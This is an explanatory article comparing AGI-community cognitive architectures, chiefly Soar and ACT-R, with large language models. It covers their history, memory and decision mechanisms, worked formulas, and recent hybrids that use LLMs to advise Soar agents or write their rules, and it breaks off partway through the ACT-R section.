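# Cognitive architectures of the AGI conference community compared with large language models

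## The AGI conferences and the idea of a cognitive architecture

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with intelligence as broad as a person's. Since 2008, a community of researchers trying to build one has met at an annual conference series. Many of its members worked on cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs of memories, processes and control, meant to support every task an agent faces once knowledge is added. They expected a general mind to need several kinds of memory, explicit reasoning and some way of making different AI methods work together. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its successors, achieved broad competence first. They are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and nobody designed a separate memory for facts or a reasoning module into them.

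### A name for an old aim

The founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s wanted machines that could think in general. The problem proved hard, and in the 1970s and 1980s most of the field turned to special-purpose systems. The term AGI grew out of dissatisfaction with that change. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, is one of the AGI community's founders. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, Wang (2007) explains that many people in the field see their work as a return to what AI first meant, and use the extra letter only to set it apart from narrower projects.

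Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for a better title, and that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but preferred it to the alternatives. "Strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, would have implied that every existing system was "weak", and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General" also evoked the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

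Goertzel (2023) writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that other contributors to the book, including Wang and the entrepreneur Peter Voss, joined the discussion. The abbreviation AGI was in use well before the book appeared. Voss (2002) used it in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter that went online in August 2002, when the book's main title was still "Real AI". Goertzel gives the book's year of publication as 2005, and Wang gives it as 2006. The editors learned later that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on nanotechnology and other future technologies.

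Researchers agreed on the name AGI but not on its meaning. In 2007 Wang and Goertzel wrote that an AGI need not solve every kind of problem, only have the potential to solve any of them "given proper experience". That definition emphasizes learning. A more common one is based on whether a machine can do what people can do. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed a practical version, defining human-level AI as able to automate most of the tasks that people perform for pay. The choice of definition matters a good deal for any comparison with LLMs. Goertzel, who doubts that LLMs are a path to AGI, granted in 2023 that an LLM with somewhat better grounding in reality and suitable interfaces could come quite close to meeting a test like Nilsson's. Judging the same system by how well it learns something unlike anything in its past could lead to a different conclusion.

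### From Bethesda to San Francisco

About 40 researchers attended the community's first workshop, in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006. Its proceedings, listed in the bibliographic database dblp under *AGI 2006*, include a chapter by Goertzel, Wang, Stan Franklin and Alexei Samsonovich comparing four AGI designs.

The first full conference, AGI-08, followed on 1–3 March 2008 at the University of Memphis, where its chair, Franklin, was a computer scientist. The call for papers, which Goertzel (2007) circulated in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, was above all for concrete projects, each with a coherent theory of intelligence as a whole, an engineering plan and some results already. It was open to symbolic, neural, evolutionary, robotic and mathematical approaches, and the programme committee included Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. The community never had an official doctrine that general intelligence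 must come from symbols. The AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Papers* range from logic and virtual pets to a plan for an artificial brain made of evolved neural network modules. The mood was hopeful, and one panel listed on the AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Conference* page was titled "Catalyzing the Coming AGI Renaissance".

Wang, Goertzel and Franklin edited the proceedings, and each led a project that belongs mainly to this community. Franklin's LIDA models a mind in which pieces of information compete for attention. Wang's NARS is a reasoning system for an agent that never has enough knowledge or time. OpenCog, which Goertzel and David Hart presented in Memphis, is a software framework in which many algorithms work on one shared memory.

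Soar and ACT-R are older academic programmes, rooted in the psychology and AI of the 1970s and 1980s. The AGI community drew on them, but they began outside it. John Laird of the University of Michigan, who leads the work on Soar, spoke in Memphis about extending it. Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon University, an ACT-R researcher, sat on the programme committee. ACT-R's main purpose has always been to explain data from psychology experiments, so it would be unfair to judge it only by its distance from AGI. An ACT-R model succeeds if it reproduces how long people take to remember a fact, even if it could never hold a conversation.

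The meetings were small at first. The organisers capped registration for AGI-09, in Arlington, Virginia, at 150, according to Goertzel's announcement, *2nd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*. The programme offered tutorials on Soar and OpenCog, and some attendees answered a survey about when human-level AI would arrive. The organisers of the AGI Conference now put annual attendance, in person and online, at more than 500. They scheduled the nineteenth conference, AGI-26, for 27–30 July 2026 at San Francisco State University. The AGI Society's call for papers, *AGI-26*, lists planned sessions on "proto-AGI" systems and on neural-symbolic methods, which join neural networks to explicit symbols. Eighteen years after the Memphis meeting, the topics still included "AGI architectures" and "knowledge representation".

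### A difference in kind

Most of this community has shared a belief that Goertzel named the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014. It holds that building and studying systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from building and studying systems with narrow scope and weak generalisation. A narrow system here is one that people must reprogram when its task or setting changes slightly. If the hypothesis is right, researchers cannot reach AGI by accumulating better narrow programs, such as chess players and translators, and have to work on the whole mind from the start.

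The rival view is that continued progress in narrow AI will lead to general intelligence. Goertzel noted in 2023 that people who came to AGI through the successes of deep learning tend to hold this view, expecting steady improvement of existing networks to get there step by step. LLMs are an awkward case for both sides because they can do a very wide range of things despite being trained on an extremely narrow basic task. That can be read as evidence that narrow and general intelligence do not differ in kind. Goertzel instead classed the LLMs of 2023 as narrow systems with an enormous range.

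The hypothesis is hard to test because it does not specify how broad a system must be before the difference appears. Its adherents also had trouble measuring progress. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, judged that a finished human-level AGI, such as a robot that could graduate from university, would be fairly easy to recognise. Measures of partial progress were far more disputed. A team that had built part of such a system had no agreed way to show how much it had achieved, and no benchmark for comparing its work with a rival's. Mainstream machine learning had plenty of benchmarks, but nearly all of them were for the narrow tasks that the AGI researchers distrusted.

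The community's designs represented knowledge in different ways. In *Cognitive Architectures*, a paper for the Memphis conference, Duch, Oentaryo and Pasquier (2008) asked how useful the existing architectures were as blueprints for AGI and sorted them into three paradigms. Symbolic systems manipulate explicit structures that a person can read, such as rules and logical statements. Emergentist systems are networks of simple units that compute with numbers, and intelligent behaviour is supposed to arise from the units' interaction. Hybrid systems use both. Goertzel's survey added a "universalist" group of designs that start from a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The best known is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which no computer can run exactly.

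These groups have become less distinct over time. The first rule-based architectures were almost purely symbolic, as Langley (2017) recounts in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*. ACT, the forerunner of ACT-R, then added numerical strengths to rules and activation levels to memories, and eventually even Soar's rules had numerical scores. By 2017 many architectures were hybrids. LLMs are emergentist, though few of the emergentist designs of 2008 were much like them.

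### What an architecture fixes

Pat Langley, who has built cognitive architectures himself, compares them to the architecture of a building, where the floors, rooms and doors stay fixed while the furniture and people change. In a mind, the memory stores, the format of their contents and the processes that use them are fixed, while the contents change. The idea owes most to Allen Newell, one of AI's founders, who argued that studying mental abilities one at a time would never produce an account of the mind.

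In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who had worked mainly on Soar, ACT-R and a newer system called Sigma, described what such architectures had come to share. They called it the Standard Model of the Mind, but Common Model is now the usual term. Rosenbloom's *Curriculum Vitae* (2019) lists a symposium under the original name in 2017 and its successor as "A Common Model of Cognition" in 2018.

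The model has five main parts. Perception and motor control link the agent to the world. Working memory holds the small amount of information the agent is currently using, and the other parts communicate through it. Declarative long-term memory holds facts. Procedural long-term memory holds knowledge of how to act, typically as production rules, which are if-then rules that apply when their conditions match the contents of working memory.

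These parts run in a repeating cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in a human mind. Within a cycle, the model can check the conditions of many rules against working memory in parallel. But each cycle ends in a single deliberate act, such as changing an item in working memory, requesting a fact from long-term memory or starting a movement. That allows about twenty acts a second. Learning happens a little at a time, as a by-product of acting. The model has no special module for planning or language, so both must arise from long chains of ordinary cycles and the knowledge that guides them.

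*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) implements, in both Soar and ACT-R, a puzzle in which an agent must measure out two litres using a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug. In the Soar version, working memory holds the current amount of water in each jug, and rules propose filling a jug, emptying it or pouring one into the other. In the shortest solution, the agent first fills the large jug, and working memory changes to show five litres in that jug and none in the small one. The agent then pours from the large jug into the small one until the small one is full, which leaves two litres in the large jug. The researchers supplied the moves and their conditions as knowledge. Soar itself contains nothing about jugs or water, so the same architecture could run a different task with different rules.

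The two versions also differ in how they avoid repeating states, which suggests that architectures sharing the Common Model can still differ in how they model the mind. The Soar agent uses its episodic memory, a record of past events, to avoid returning to a state it has already visited. The ACT-R model has a rule against repeating a state, but it does not take long-term outcomes into account, and Ganeriwala and colleagues note that it can still loop unless someone adds a planning mechanism.

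Ganeriwala and colleagues describe the most direct test of the model, a study by Andrea Stocco and colleagues. Stocco's team matched the model's parts to regions of the brain and tested how well its pattern of connections explained brain scans of people doing several different tasks. It did far better than the alternative layouts they tried. This supports the model as a rough map of human cognition, at least compared with those alternatives, but it is not evidence that a machine with the same layout would be intelligent.

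The other support is that separate research programmes converged on similar designs. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord questioned whether this convergence is strong enough evidence, and also argued that the model has a glaring omission. Their doubt about convergence has some force, because the programmes were not entirely independent. Laird and Rosenbloom created Soar with Newell at Carnegie Mellon, where ACT-R also took shape.

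Langley pointed to a more practical weakness, which concerns understanding stories that leave things unstated. If an employee who wants a raise tells his boss that he knows where she went on the night she told her husband she was working late, most readers recognize blackmail, although nobody mentions it. They have to assume what the boss wants to hide and what the employee thinks she will do. Traditional architectures have trouble with such gaps because they can generally apply a rule only when all its conditions match. Langley found in 2017 that architecture researchers had paid little attention to this kind of understanding.

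### How a language model works

LLMs learn from text, even though it leaves things out. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next, and training compares these probabilities with the actual next token. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, often many billions of numbers, to shrink the penalty slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters rules or facts by hand. The network picks up spelling, chemistry and people's motives to the extent that they help predict text.

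To write, the model chooses a token from its forecast, adds it to the text and runs again. The weights normally stay fixed during this process, however long a conversation lasts. Apart from its weights, the model can use only its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. It can pick up a new word or follow an unfamiliar pattern from examples in that window, sometimes very well. It loses what it learned when the examples leave the window, unless other software has saved that information and puts it back.

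A network with only this training continues text rather than answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. At first the scores mostly reflected what human raters preferred. Later, developers also scored models on whether a mathematical answer was correct or a program passed its tests, and models learned to write out long stretches of reasoning before answering. "It predicts the next word" still describes how an LLM produces its output, but no longer covers everything that the training rewards.

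The table lists the typical commitments of each side. Individual architectures differ from it in places, and software around an LLM can add some of what the model lacks.

| Design question | Cognitive architectures | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Rules and facts that people write, plus the agent's own experience | Very large bodies of text, then further training on answers and problems |
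| Form of knowledge | Separate items such as rules and facts, often with numbers attached | Weights spread across a network, plus the text in the context window |
| Control | A fixed cycle that selects one deliberate act at a time | Repeated choice of the next token, with any plan in the text or implicit in the network |
| Learning during use | Lasting and incremental changes to long-term memory | Temporary adaptation within the context window, with the weights unchanged |

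## Soar: rules, goals and learning from impasses

In Soar, an agent does almost everything by choosing operators, which are actions that change the current situation. An operator can be physical, such as stacking a block, or mental, such as adding two numbers or looking up a fact. The agent starts in one state and applies operators until it reaches a state that satisfies its goal. Soar grew out of research on problem solving that began in 1956. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom built the first version in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Laird's *Soar User's Manual* covers version 4, which ran in four dialects of Lisp by January 1986 and could already learn from its own problem solving.

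*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar 9.6, which is free, open-source software written in C and C++. Soar's central hypothesis is that researchers can capture how the mind works at a level above its neurons. Most knowledge in Soar therefore consists of symbols, and numbers attached to them influence which item the agent retrieves or chooses.

### The decision cycle

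Working memory in Soar is a graph. Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that each element has an identifier, an attribute and a value, for example "block 1, colour, red". The value can be another identifier, so "block 1, on, block 2" links two objects. The conditions of a production rule are patterns of such elements, with variables in place of particular objects. Soar matches a rule by finding every way to fill in the variables that makes all its conditions true. Suppose a rule proposes moving a block to the table if it sits on another block and has nothing on top of it. If there are three stacks of two blocks, the rule matches three times and proposes three operators.

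The cycle begins with input. Soar adds new information from the senses to working memory, along with anything the agent has just retrieved from its other memories.

Next, all the matching rules fire in parallel. Some add useful descriptions of the situation. For example, a robot might have a rule that labels an object "close enough to pick up" if it is within eight inches, so that other rules need not repeat the measurement. Other rules propose operators, and others add preferences for comparing the proposals. A preference can rank one operator above another, mark an operator as the best or worst, reject it or give it a number. One rule's output may complete another rule's conditions, so the rules fire in waves until nothing new matches. Conclusions from this phase last only as long as the facts behind them. If a rule has proposed moving forward because the path is clear, the proposal disappears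 when an obstacle comes into range.

A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to select one operator. The rules that carry out the operator fire, and their changes persist after the rules stop matching. An agent counting the objects in a room, for example, keeps its new total. Finally, the output phase sends commands to the motors or requests to the memories, and the cycle starts again. Laird puts the limit for real-time behaviour at around 50 milliseconds a cycle and reports that Soar stays within it even with millions of items in long-term memory.

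Older rule-based programs picked and fired a single rule in each cycle. That rule had to contain both an action and its conditions, with no separate place for reasons to prefer something else. Soar's rules are smaller pieces of knowledge that all contribute to one decision. For instance, a programmer can add a rule that rejects any move taking a block from a finished tower, without changing the rules that propose moves.

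### Impasses and substates

A Soar agent reaches an impasse when its knowledge does not settle what to do next. Many AI programs choose at random or stop in this situation, but Soar reasons further. An impasse arises if no rule has proposed an operator, or if several operators tie because the preferences among them are missing or contradictory. It also arises if the agent selects an operator such as "clean the room" that no rule can carry out directly, so the same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next.

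Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a separate area of working memory for resolving it. The substate has its own operators and preferences but can read everything in the original state. The same decision cycle runs there, so the agent can imagine the results of different actions, search its memories or ask a person for help. Planning in Soar consists of ordinary decisions made inside substates. If the agent reaches another impasse in the substate, Soar creates a further substate.

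Soar breaks a large action into smaller ones the same way. In one of Laird's examples, no rule directly carries out "move block", so Soar creates a substate in which it selects "pick up" and then "put down". Each of these leads to simpler commands for moving the arm and opening or closing the gripper. Nobody has to write out the full sequence in advance, and the agent can change its plan partway through. If it is considering which of several blocks to stack and someone removes all but one, the tie and its substate disappear.

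The basic operation of an LLM has no equivalent of an impasse, because the network produces a next token however little it has learned about the subject. Models trained to reason at length often write more before answering a hard question, but they have no fixed mechanism that detects missing knowledge and starts a separate process to find it.

### How chunking writes a rule

Resolving an impasse takes time, and chunking saves an agent from repeating the work. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presents chunking as a general way to learn rules from the experience of pursuing goals.

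An agent has three blocks, A, B and C, on a table, and its goal is to put A on B. It has a rule that proposes every legal way of putting one block on another. There are six, since each block can go on either of the other two. The agent has no rules for comparing them, so the six proposals tie.

In the substate, the agent tries the moves on an imagined copy of the situation. It finds that putting A on B, unlike putting C on A, produces what the goal requires. A rule in the substate therefore marks putting A on B as "best" in the original state, which resolves the impasse.

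As soon as the new preference appears, chunking traces the reasoning backwards to find out which facts in the original state it depended on. The preference came from a successful evaluation, which came from comparing the imagined position with the goal. The imagined position came from the proposed operator, which specified a block and a destination. The evaluation and the imagined position existed only in the substate, so chunking leaves them out. It keeps the operator and the goal, replaces the particular blocks with variables and adds a rule to procedural memory:

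> If a proposed operator would put block *x* on block *y*, and the goal includes having *x* on *y*, then mark that operator as best.

Block C does not appear in the rule because the successful line of reasoning never tested it. The next time the agent needs to put any block on another, the rule fires along with all the others and there is no impasse.

The new rule is only as good as the reasoning that produced it. Suppose the agent now has to build a tower with A on B and B on C, starting with all three on the table. The rule marks both "put A on B" and "put B on C" as best, although starting with A would cover B and force the agent to undo that move. That leaves the agent with a tie between fewer moves, and it has to look further ahead to choose. Laird writes that a recent redesign of chunking ensures that new rules are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate and do not generalise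 too far from it, but a rule will still be flawed if that reasoning was short-sighted.

Chunking also requires a substate's decisions to be deterministic, so it does not operate when numeric preferences have settled a choice. It can store only what the substate produced, so any fact the agent needs but cannot work out has to come from perception, another memory or a teacher.

### Learning from reward and remembering

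Laird's group later extended Soar beyond rules and chunking. One addition was reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's choices according to the rewards that follow. Some rules give an operator a number, *Q*, that estimates how much reward the agent can expect if it chooses that operator in the current situation. After the operator has run, Soar updates the estimate. In the simplest case, with one such rule, the update is

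*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* + γ*Q′* − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *Q′* is the estimate for the next operator chosen, γ sets how much future reward counts, and α sets the size of the adjustment. If *Q* is 2, *r* is 1, *Q′* is 3, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the outcome was worth 3.7 instead of the expected 2, so *Q* rises to 2.17.

Soar uses these numbers only when the other preferences don't decide the choice. A programmer can therefore write rules that stop a robot, from the start, from colliding with things, and let it learn by trial and error which of the remaining options to choose.

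Semantic memory holds facts. It is separate from working memory because matching rules becomes much slower as working memory grows. To retrieve a fact, a rule places a partial description in a buffer, such as "a room with a trash can", and Soar returns the best match. It favours facts that the agent has used recently or often and facts linked to what is already in working memory, a method it took from ACT-R. For an agent in a canoe, the word "bank" is thus more likely to bring up the side of a river than a financial institution. A Soar model used this memory for a psychological test in which people find one word that goes with three others ("cheese" for "swiss", "cake" and "cottage"). The difficulty of each problem for the best version of the model closely matched its difficulty for people (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Soar still cannot learn new facts automatically, so an agent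 has to decide to store them.

Episodic memory, by contrast, automatically records the contents of the top state after every decision, storing only what has changed. An agent can later retrieve a past situation from a partial description and move forwards or backwards from there. Retrieving recent episodes takes constant time, but finding old ones gradually takes longer as the record grows.

In an example from Laird that uses all of these memories, an agent is told to picture the word "WOW", turn it upside down and say when it last saw that person's sister. A spatial-visual system, another later addition, rotates the image and recognises "MOM". Semantic memory supplies the word's meaning and the identity of the mother's sister, and episodic memory supplies the most recent meeting with her. Rules make each request and pass the result along.

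### Simulated pilots and a robot that takes lessons

Soar's largest application was TacAir-Soar, which controlled simulated aircraft in military training. Jones, Laird and Nielsen report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1998) that it could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions. In the 1997 exercise Synthetic Theater of War, it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 continuous hours. Its pilots followed complex plans, coordinated with people and other simulated forces, and accepted new orders in flight.

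The project began in 1992. By 2022 TacAir-Soar had more than 8,000 rules. It and a sister system for helicopters were still the largest systems built in Soar. The 1997 exercise is good evidence that a rule-based agent can work continuously and cover a whole professional field. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the system's knowledge was specific to that field.

Later work on interactive task learning aimed to let agents learn new tasks from a teacher. Its main example is Rosie, a Soar agent that has run in simulations, on mobile robots and on a tabletop robot arm. Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, sudoku and river-crossing puzzles. A teacher explains a game in restricted English, and Rosie learns its goal, its legal moves, the conditions for losing and terms such as "captured". It can learn a game from one lesson, without a large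 set of examples. Rosie has also learned to make deliveries on a mobile robot and, in simulation, to patrol a building and raise the alarm if there is a fire.

*Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) explains how an instructable Soar agent divides such learning among its memories. Semantic memory links the word "red" to the vision system's symbol for that colour. When the agent is taught a new verb, episodic memory automatically records the lesson. The agent later works through the recorded steps again, and chunking turns them into rules for carrying out the action.

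Rosie still depends on built-in rules and facts to understand instructions, and it cannot handle unrestricted language. Laird, who had worked on Soar for 40 years by 2022, rated it on fifteen abilities that a human-like agent should have, many of them from a list by Newell. He gave eight a "yes", including real-time operation and planning. He gave five a "partial", including language and learning from experience, and gave a sense of self and common sense a "no". He added that a harsher judge would turn many of the yeses into partials, since a few successful demonstrations do not show that an ability extends to every task. Most of all, he missed an agent that could start with its architecture and some innate knowledge and make itself broadly capable. He wrote that Rosie does not get very far without close human guidance.

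### The cost of writing knowledge by hand

The difficulty of putting knowledge into an AI system by hand is known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Somebody has to work out what an expert knows, express it in a formal notation and check that each new rule works with the existing ones. Thousands of rules gave TacAir-Soar broad competence in military flying, but very little of that knowledge would help an agent bake a cake, and a new field would need new rules.

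Soar's researchers tried several ways around this besides instruction. An agent can load facts from existing databases such as WordNet, which records the meanings of words and the links between them. *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain* (van Lent and Laird) described Observo-Soar, which learned tasks by watching an expert demonstrate them. The expert did not have to explain anything, but someone still had to demonstrate each task.

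LLMs avoid the bottleneck by learning from the enormous amount of knowledge people had already written down in ordinary language. Training on that text takes a great deal of computing power, but the same process covers subjects as different as baking and aviation. However, the resulting knowledge is hard to inspect. If a Soar agent makes a bad decision, a programmer can find the rules that produced it and change them, whereas an LLM has no separate rule to correct.

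Laird left open why Soar agents lack common sense. They might be missing the right knowledge, or Soar's memories and learning methods might be unable to represent and acquire it. LLMs have since learned a good deal of common sense from text, so gathering it no longer looks hopeless. But their memory and learning are very different from Soar's, so Soar may still be unable to represent and acquire this knowledge.

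### Getting task knowledge from a language model

An impasse is a natural point for a Soar agent to consult an LLM, because the agent's own knowledge has run out. In *CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products or other items to users, the Soar agent describes the impasse to an LLM, which advises it on how to resolve it. Chunking then stores the solution as a permanent rule, so the agent need not ask again, but this means a wrong answer can also become permanent.

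Laird and his colleagues Robert Wray and James Kirk have concentrated on checking a language model's responses. They were working on prompts for Soar agents by 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. *Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language Models* (Joshi and Ustun, 2023) describes their later method, STARS (Search Tree, Analyze, Repair and Select). The agent first fills in prompt templates with details of its task and collects several of the model's most probable responses. It then analyses how useful each one is in the current situation. A robot might be unable to carry out a suggested action, for example, or the action might be impossible where the robot is. The agent tries to repair flawed responses, and the LLM then selects the best candidate.

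That last step did not improve the agent's task completion rate in the evaluation that Joshi and Ustun discuss. They prefer to leave the choice of action to the architecture and treat the LLM as a memory that supplies suggestions. They also question whether the search through many responses fits Soar's decision cycle. Their alternative, training special prompt inputs for each operator, was only a proposal and needed extensions to the Sigma architecture.

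An LLM can also write Soar's rules. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *NL2GenSym* on 100 puzzles about measuring water with jugs, each described in plain English. One LLM reads the description, reference material on Soar and examples of working rules, then writes a set of rules for Soar to run. An LLM with a second prompt reads the record of the run, including any impasses and the number of decision cycles, and suggests improvements. The first LLM then tries again, and the system adds the best rules so far to the examples.

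The researchers compared the results with a basic set of handwritten rules and with LLMs that had a single attempt. Without an example of working rules, the LLMs solved none of the puzzles. The table shows their results with one example, the handwritten set. A run counted as a failure if it passed 500,000 decision cycles. The minimum needed to solve each puzzle averaged about eight cycles.

| Source of the rules | Solved, all puzzles | Solved, easy | Solved, hard | Average cycles when solved |
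|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic handwritten rules | 84% | 100% | 47% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 55% | 76% | 20% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, one attempt | 66% | 84% | 47% | 20,670 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 96% | 77% | 14 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen-Max | 91% | 96% | 87% | 16 |

The most striking difference is in the number of cycles, but much of it comes from a weak baseline. The handwritten rules were deliberately simple and did little to guide the search. Jugs of seven and nine litres allow at most 80 combinations of whole litres, so a program that kept track of the combinations it had already reached would never need thousands of steps. An experienced Soar programmer could have written much better rules. NL2GenSym also sometimes failed on easy puzzles, which the basic rules always solved.

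The system did find useful strategies by itself. For one puzzle with the seven- and nine-litre jugs, its rules predicted the result of each move and ruled out any that led back to an earlier state. They needed 17.5 cycles on average, against a minimum of 13. When Yuan and colleagues removed the critic, which provided feedback, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points and the average run again took more than a thousand times the minimum. This suggests that LLMs can reduce the labour of writing rules if there is a reliable way to test them. Soar can check the solution to a water-jug puzzle exactly, but a rule for a home robot would be much harder to test. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that the repeated attempts are expensive and do not always bring improvement. Their models date from early 2025, so the zero score without examples is a poor guide to current models' abilities.

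Laird's group also proposed a closer combination in 2023, which Yuan and colleagues summarise as adding a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, to Soar as a new memory. The transformer would learn continuously from the agent's own experience, not just from outside text, and use similarities with past situations to predict what comes next. The proposal addresses a weakness in Soar, which Laird had said still lacked the ability to learn to predict the effects of actions, and one in ordinary LLMs, which do not update their weights as an agent gains experience.

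## ACT-R: a model of human memory and timing

ACT-R is a theory of human cognition in the form of a computer program. John Anderson, Christian Lebiere and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it to explain how people remember, make choices and acquire skills, in detail down to fractions of a second. The theory includes no forecast about AGI, and its models succeed if they behave as people do, including when people are slow, forgetful or wrong.

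ACT-R stands for "adaptive control of thought–rational". In *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) call it the most widely used architecture in the psychological sciences, with about 1,000 publications. A researcher builds an ACT-R model by adding knowledge about a task to the architecture, then compares the model's choices and response times with those of human participants.

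### Modules, buffers and one rule at a time

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes ACT-R's design. Separate modules handle different kinds of information. One part of the visual system finds where things are and another identifies them. A manual module controls the hands, a declarative module retrieves facts, and a goal module tracks what the person is trying to do. The modules run at the same time, and each can do a great deal in parallel. The declarative module, for instance, searches many memories at once.

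Each module passes its results through a buffer that holds only one chunk. In ACT-R a chunk is a unit of declarative knowledge, such as "3 + 4 = 7", and is unrelated to the rules that Soar learns by chunking. Production rules can respond only to what is in the buffers. Anderson and colleagues compare this to awareness, because people notice the object they are attending to but not everything in their field of view.

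ACT-R fires one rule per cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds. The rule changes the buffers or sends a request to a module. ACT-R is more strictly serial than Soar, which fires all matching rules together and is serial only in choosing an operator.

Psychologists can measure the effects of this limit. In one experiment, participants named the pitch of a tone aloud and pressed a key to show the position of an object on a screen. After training on the tasks separately, they took 445 milliseconds for the tone and 279 for the position. When they did both at once, they took only slightly longer, 456 and 283 milliseconds. The ACT-R model of the experiment reproduces this result because detecting a tone takes longer than detecting a position, so the two tasks need a rule at different moments. According to the theory, two well-practised tasks that use different senses and movements should delay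 each other by at most 50 milliseconds, the time one rule takes. Later experiments found delays within that range, probably of 20 to 40 milliseconds, but psychologists disagreed about whether a central bottleneck caused them.

Anderson's team linked ACT-R's buffers to regions of the brain, so the theory could also be tested with brain scans. Scans of people solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle showed three regions responding to the number of subgoals. This raised doubts about ACT-R's single goal buffer, and the team acknowledged that several modules might share the work.

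### Choosing and learning rules

When several rules match, ACT-R compares their utilities, which are numbers that reflect how well each rule has paid off. In the current version, a reward changes the utility *U* of a rule that fired earlier:

*U* ← *U* + α[(*R* − Δ*t*) − *U*]

Here *R* is the reward, Δ*t* is the time since the rule fired, and α is the learning rate. If *U* is 5, *R* is 10, Δ*t* is 2 and α is 0.2, the utility rises to 5.6. Rules that fire shortly before a reward gain the most. ACT-R also adds random noise to the utilities, so it does not always choose the rule with the highest utility.

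ACT-R includes this noise because people don't always choose the best option. In a 1964 experiment, participants guessed which of two buttons would light up, and one of them lit up 90% of the time. Always choosing that button would have earned the best score, but people in such experiments tend to choose each option about as often as it succeeds. The 2004 version of ACT-R computed a rule's utility from its estimated chance of success and its cost. After enough practice, its model of this experiment would choose the better button with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−1.8), or 86%.

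ACT-R also learns new rules by merging two that fire in succession. Suppose a participant has memorised that "vanilla" goes with the number 7. At first, one rule starts a memory search for the number and a second types it. The merged rule types 7 as soon as "vanilla" appears, with no retrieval. Soar uses a newly learned rule at once, but in the 2004 version of ACT-R the new rule starts with no chance of being chosen. It gains strength each time ACT-R merges the same two rules again, so skill grows gradually.

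### Activation, forgetting and retrieval time

The best-known part of ACT-R is its account of memory. Every fact has a base-level activation, *B*, that depends on when the person has used it:

*B* = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ^−*d*)

Here *t*ⱼ is the number of seconds since the *j*th use, and *d* is the rate of decay, normally 0.5. Each use leaves a trace that fades quickly at first and then more slowly, and the traces add up. Anderson took the equation from an analysis of how the pattern of an item's past occurrences predicts whether someone will need it again. On this view, forgetting is a sensible way to keep useful facts easy to retrieve.

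Take a fact that someone used 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. The traces are 1/√4 = 0.5 and 1/√100 = 0.1, so *B* = ln(0.6) = −0.51. The full activation, *A*, adds a contribution from the current context, but with nothing relevant in the context, *A* equals *B*. Two more formulas give the probability *P* of retrieving the fact and the time *T* it takes:

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*A* − τ)/*s*)

*T* = *Fe*^−*A*

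The threshold τ is the activation a fact needs for retrieval, *s* is the amount of noise, and *F* converts activation into seconds. If *F* is 1 second, retrieval takes 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 seconds. With a threshold of −1 and noise of 0.4, retrieval succeeds 77% of the time. If the person uses the fact again and needs it one second later, the traces sum to about 1.55 and the retrieval time falls to 0.65 seconds. But if an hour passes without another use, the chance of recalling the fact drops below 1%.

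These results depend heavily on the settings. The online simulator *Run ACT-R Simulation* has a default threshold of 0. With that threshold and the same noise, the first retrieval would succeed only 22% of the time, and a failed search would take one second. ACT-R never deletes a fact, as *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* points out, but it cannot retrieve one with too little activation. Some language-model agents also rank their memories partly by recency.

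### Fits to human data

The context term explains the fan effect, in which people take longer to recognise a fact about something if they know many other facts about it. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants spent ten days practising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three.

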